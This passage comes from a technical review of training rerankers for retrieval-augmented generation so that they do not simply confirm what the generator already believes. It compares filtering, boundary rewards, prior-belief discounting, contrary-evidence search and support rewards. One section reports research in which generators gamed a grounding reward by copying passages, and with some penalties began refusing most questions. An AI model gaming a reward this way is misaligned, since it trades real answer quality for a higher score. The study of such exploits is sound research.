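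How many such questions remain depends on how often distractors mislead the generator. In the earlier example, with k = 0.6, f = 0.9 and t = 0.8 for the plain search, the search fails on 22% of all questions. This includes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 10.8% that the generator knew and 0.4 × (1 − 0.72) = 11.2% that it didn't, so the generator knew the answers to almost half of the remaining questions.

The real share is probably much lower. On HotpotQA's test questions, Qwen2.5-14B was right 30.2% of the time closed-book and 47.4% after a plain search, so the 52.6% it missed after searching would pass the filter. If passages led it to miss 17% of the questions it had answered correctly closed-book, as they did with Qwen3-8B, these known questions would make up 0.302 × 0.17 / 0.526, or about a tenth, of those that pass. Agreement would then earn only about 0.10 on the questions that pass, which almost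 any competent search could beat.

A closed-book filter would close the gap completely. The developer would ask the generator each training question several times without passages and drop any question it ever answered correctly. One drawback is that the selector would get no training in keeping distractors away from a generator that can already answer without passages, and this protection may account for much of the accuracy that feedback adds.

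The developer would also have to rerun the filter for each new generator. In *Glasseek* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, without retrieval, while open-weight models based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. A filter built with one of those open-weight models would keep many questions that GPT-5.5 can answer without retrieval.

### Rewarding passages that make the question moderately hard

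BAR-RAG, the system in *Rethinking the Reranker*, favours passages on which the generator succeeds about half the time. If p is the success rate and c is the target, this boundary reward is

reward = min(p / c, (1 − p) / (1 − c))

With c = 0.5, the reward is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.4 at p = 0.2 or 0.8, and 0 when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. A selector therefore earns nothing from this reward if it only preserves a correct answer that the generator already gives consistently without retrieval. This should weaken the selector's incentive to agree with the generator, although BAR-RAG's purpose is to make generators cope better with noisy retrieval.

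The reward can favor irrelevant passages over helpful ones when the generator already answers correctly about half the time without retrieval. Suppose it correctly answers "cholera" in five out of ten closed-book attempts. Passages about car batteries leave that rate unchanged and receive the full reward of 1, while a cholera passage that raises the rate to nine in ten receives 0.2.

The reward also doesn't distinguish passages that correct the generator from passages that mislead it. With f = 0.9, a correct passage on an unknown question gives p = 0.9 and a distractor on a known question gives p = 0.1, but both get a reward of 0.2. A second reward, with a fifth of the weight, favors passages with high original retrieval scores, but this only partly offsets the problem.

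BAR-RAG also filters its questions. For each one, the selector makes eight selections of passages and the generator answers ten times from each. BAR-RAG keeps the question if average accuracy is between 25% and 85% and the variance in accuracy between selections is above 0.02. This removes questions the generator almost always gets right, but it should let through many that the generator sometimes gets right regardless of the passages. If the generator is right half the time on such a question, chance alone produces an average variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.025, which is above the threshold.

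The two models train in turn for three rounds, with one frozen while the other trains. With Qwen2.5-7B, average exact match over seven question sets was 37.2% after one round, 38.8% after two and 39.1% after three. A generator fine-tuned on ordinary retrieved passages scored 31.8%.

The table shows what happened on three of those sets when the researchers removed one part at a time.

| Version of BAR-RAG | Average exact match, % |
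|---|---|
| Complete | 44.2 |
| Without the relevance reward | 43.5 |
| Without the citation reward | 42.7 |
| Without training the selector | 42.2 |
| Without the boundary reward | 40.2 |
| Without training the generator | 36.8 |
| Without filtering the questions | 35.6 |

Filtering made the largest difference. Training the selector on unfiltered questions gave a worse result than not training it. This is consistent with the selector learning poor selection patterns from uninformative questions, but the scores don't show what those patterns are. Even with the filter, training the selector did not always help. On HotpotQA, the version without this training scored 41.9%, compared with 38.8% for the complete system.

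BAR-RAG discards the selector after training, and the generator then reads passages from an ordinary retriever. The final gains therefore cannot come from a private code between the two models, and users never see what the selector would have chosen. But this approach does not give developers a better reranker. If a system keeps both components, training the generator partly on random selections, as REAL-X does for classifiers, would address a private code, but it would not stop the selector from favoring passages that agree with the generator.

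*Rethinking the Reranker* raises self-confirmation by name and reports a test for it. The researchers removed every passage that the trained generator had cited and asked it to answer again. Exact match fell from 46.9% to 20.4% on Natural Questions and from 38.8% to 12.2% on HotpotQA. Keeping only the cited passages left accuracy almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the generator relies on the passages it cites, but the test does not evaluate the selector, which did not help choose those passages.

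### Discounting what the generator already believes

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GainRAG*, come closest to addressing prior belief directly. They point out that a high probability for the reference answer could come from either the passage or the generator's memory. Their method therefore compares the generator's predictions with and without the passage. For each possible next token v, it computes

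adjusted P(v) ∝ P(v | q, d) × [P(v | q, d) / P(v | q)]^α

with α = 0.5. Tokens that the passage makes more likely gain weight, and those it makes less likely lose weight. The method then computes the perplexity of the reference answer from these adjusted probabilities. For an answer of one token, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability. The selector learns to give each passage a share of the total in proportion to 1 / (perplexity + 1).

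The Tesla question illustrates the adjustment. Suppose "cholera" and "malaria" are the only possible answers and each is one token. Without documents, one generator gives the correct answer, "cholera", a probability of 0.8, and another gives it 0.2. All probabilities in this example are invented. The table compares the shares the selector would learn with and without the adjustment.

| Passage | Knows: P(cholera) with passage | Knows: share before → after, % | Doesn't know: P(cholera) with passage | Doesn't know: share before → after, % |
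|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera passage | 0.95 | 48 → 52 | 0.90 | 69 → 72 |
| Car batteries | 0.80 | 43 → 46 | 0.20 | 24 → 24 |
| Malaria page | 0.10 | 9 → 2 | 0.05 | 7 → 3 |

When the generator knows the answer, the car battery passage still gets almost as large a share as the evidence. The passage doesn't change the probabilities, so the adjustment doesn't change its score. The adjustment affects the malaria page most, reducing its share from 9% to 2%. In this example, discounting prior belief trains the selector more strongly not to contradict a generator that is right.

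With only two possible answers, the adjustment can change the gaps between passages but not their order. With more possible answers, as there are in practice, it can also change the order. Removing the adjustment lowered the average of exact match and F1 by only 1.0 points on HotpotQA and 1.9 on 2WikiQA. Each test set had 500 questions, so differences of that size could be noise.

Another part of GainRAG makes self-confirmation easier. Before the selector chooses, the generator writes about a hundred words of background on the question, and this text joins the candidate pool. The prompt tells the generator to write "N/A" if it is unsure, but a generator that produces the malaria story with high confidence would still add it to the pool. The selector chose generated text for half of the questions in 2WikiQA. Adding this text raised the average score on that dataset from 26.0 to 30.2, so dropping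 it would lose a meaningful gain.

The same study also shows a risk in judging selectors by the generator's accuracy. Without the generated background, training sometimes improved the generator's answers while making the selector's top passage less likely to contain the reference answer. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that passages can help by offering hints, but it could also happen if the selector had learned to choose passages that don't change correct closed-book answers.

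A developer could instead limit how far feedback can move the selector. *CAR* (2026) starts from an existing relevance ranking and swaps pairs of passages only where the generator's behaviour justifies it. RRPO's penalty for drifting from the original reranker has a similar effect. These limits should reduce self-confirmation if the original ranking is good, but they restrict useful corrections just as much and don't correct errors that the original ranking already favours.

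### Looking for contrary evidence

A selector can only choose a correction that is in its candidate pool. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) describes a system that searches for corrections. GPT-4o drafts an answer from ordinary search results, then writes queries meant to find evidence against that draft. A smaller model scores how strongly each new passage contradicts the draft. If any passage scores at least 0.5, GPT-4o revises its answer using both sets of passages. For a draft that says "malaria", this search would make the cholera passage much more likely to appear.

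Ravishankara tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and it scored 79.8% with one fixed document collection and 80.1% with another. Self-RAG and CRAG, two earlier methods that check retrieved passages before answering, scored between 71.1% and 73.9%. The comparison is imperfect because Ravishankara recreated both methods by prompting GPT-4o, which also graded the answers.

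The search for objections has drawbacks beyond the extra computation. On the second collection, FVA-RAG was right on 124 questions that Self-RAG got wrong, but wrong on 60 that Self-RAG got right. That collection contained more counter-evidence than the first, and FVA-RAG rejected 239 drafts instead of 200, but it answered only about two more questions correctly.

One reason may be that the system rejects a draft over a single strong-looking objection, regardless of the quality of the objection's source. If each of three misguided passages independently has a 10% chance of passing the threshold, a correct draft has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of rejection.

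The balance also depends on the share of drafts that are wrong. If the search fixes 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of right ones, it raises accuracy only when fewer than about 86% of drafts are right. TruthfulQA favours the method because its questions tend to produce wrong answers, and ordinary questions may not.

Always pairing a passage that agrees with the closed-book answer with a contrary one would not work either. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 switched to the contrary answer about 35% of the time when given such a pair. At that rate, if 60% of closed-book answers are right (k = 0.6), the rule would turn 0.6 × 0.35 = 21% of all answers from right to wrong. It would fix only 0.4 × 0.35 = 14%, even if every contrary passage shown against a wrong answer were correct, so the selector still has to judge which contrary passages are likely to be true.

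#### Training on questions that contain false beliefs

CoRM-RAG, the system in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, trains a selector, unlike FVA-RAG. A language model rewrites each training question in five ways. Some versions contain a false assumption, such as a question about Apple's chief executive that assumes Steve Jobs still runs the company. Others add an unrelated sentence. A teacher model, Qwen3-14B, then answers each version using each candidate passage, and the passage's score is the share of versions that the teacher answers correctly. A small reranker learns to predict these scores.

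Rewarding passages that keep the generator's answer right despite a false premise could help on questions it can already answer, where rewarding plain correctness gives the cholera passage and the car battery passage the same score. Suppose a false premise makes the generator abandon its right answer in three of five versions with the car battery passage, but in none with the cholera passage. The car battery passage then scores 0.4 and the cholera passage 1, which rewards the selector for choosing evidence even when the generator knows the answer.

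The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B with passages from four rerankers. Biased-NQ consists of Natural Questions rewritten to include false beliefs or distractions.

| Reranker | Natural Questions, % | Biased-NQ, % | TruthfulQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on relevance labels | 46.1 | 40.9 | 35.5 |
| Trained on the biased questions with yes/no labels | 54.3 | 48.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to rank passages | 54.5 | 51.0 | 46.5 |
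| CoRM-RAG | 53.9 | 52.6 | 47.0 |

CoRM-RAG beats the standard reranker by 11.7 points on Biased-NQ. Much of this gain probably comes from training on suitable questions, since the reranker with yes/no labels also beats the standard one, by 7.1 points there and 8.2 on the original questions. CoRM-RAG's own contribution is clearer in the drop caused by the biases, which is 1.3 points, compared with 5.2 for the standard reranker and 6.3 for the one with yes/no labels.

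The false beliefs in this training belong to an imagined user, not the generator. TruthfulQA comes closer to testing the generator's own false beliefs, because its misconceptions are common in the text that models learn from. On that benchmark, CoRM-RAG's lead over the reranker with yes/no labels shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.2. A developer could adapt the method by putting the generator's own wrong closed-book answers in the questions, though the paper does not test this.

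Once trained, the reranker takes 215 milliseconds per question, about as long as the standard one. Most of the extra computation happens earlier, when the teacher has to answer from every candidate passage under every rewrite. Refusing to answer when no passage scores well also loses some correct answers. If the system declines half of the questions in Biased-NQ, accuracy rises from 52.6% on all questions to 78.0% on those it answers. But it then answers only 39.0% of all questions correctly, so it has withheld correct answers to 13.6%.

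### Requiring support as well as correctness

A developer could also reward the selector only when the generator's answer is correct and the selected passages support it. On the penicillin question, the selector would no longer be rewarded for choosing the passage about bread mould, even though the generator still answers "Alexander Fleming".

This would change the training updates from known questions. Suppose the pool holds a correct passage, a passage with no answer and a distractor. Their rewards become 1, 0 and 0. If each is equally likely to be selected, the updates are about +0.22, −0.11 and −0.11, compared with +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2 when the reward is correctness alone. The distractor would get the same penalty as the passage with no answer.

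Requiring support would not reduce the reward for agreeing with the generator, though. A selector that always picks an agreeing passage still gets a reward of 0.60 in the main example, because passages support all of the generator's right answers. A truth-seeking selector gets 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.77, slightly less than the 0.78 it got before. The requirement removes the reward for uninformative passages but adds no incentive to correct the generator.

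Rewarding support without checking correctness would be much worse, since the malaria page fully supports "malaria". Such a reward is easy to exploit even when used for its intended purpose. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained generators to maximise the share of their sentences that a checker judged to be supported by the passages. Qwen3.5-9B learned to copy, and on ASQA the copied share of its text rose from 38.8% to 72.8% while its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but exact match fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

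Simple penalties limited copying, but refusals increased. With a penalty for drifting from the original model, the amount of copying stayed near its old level, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. A penalty for copying cut the copied share to 11.8%, but the model then refused 64.5% of the questions.

Pham and colleagues got better results by scoring each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the median error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences rose by 46%. Exact match on ASQA stayed within one point of the original. The models also refused less often, including on questions that their passages did not answer.

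These experiments trained generators, so they show how optimisation can exploit a support reward but not what a selector would learn from one. A selector might, for example, favour passages with short sentences that are easy to copy. The reward also depends on the checker, and the entailment checkers that Abbas and colleagues tested did no better than chance. Support labels also didn't reliably improve the retrievers that Ghosh and colleagues trained.

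The table lists the changes by the route to self-confirmation that each should block, judging from its mechanism.

| Change | Route it should block | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop questions that a plain search answers (s3) | Most reward for preserving known answers, except where distractors had misled the generator | Discards 59% of the training questions | 7 to 8 points above a plain search, but no run without the filter |
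| Drop questions answered closed-book | All reward for preserving known answers | No practice at excluding distractors on known questions, and a new filter for each generator | No direct test |
| Reward success near one half (BAR-RAG) | Reward for leaving a settled right answer alone | 80 generated answers per question, and useless passages can score best | 4.0 points from the boundary reward, with the selector discarded after training |
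| Discount prior belief (GainRAG) | Little, because uninformative passages keep their scores | A second set of predictions without passages | 1.0 and 1.9 points on small test sets |
| Search for evidence against the draft (FVA-RAG) | Pools that contain no correction | Extra searches, and some right answers lost | 124 questions gained and 60 lost against Self-RAG, without training a selector |
| Train on questions with false beliefs (CoRM-RAG) | Full reward for uninformative passages on known questions | A teacher's answer for every passage and rewrite | 4.6 points over a reranker trained on the same questions, but only 1.2 on common misconceptions |
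| Require support as well as correctness | Reward for uninformative passages | A reliable checker, and safeguards against copying | Tests of support rewards on generators only |
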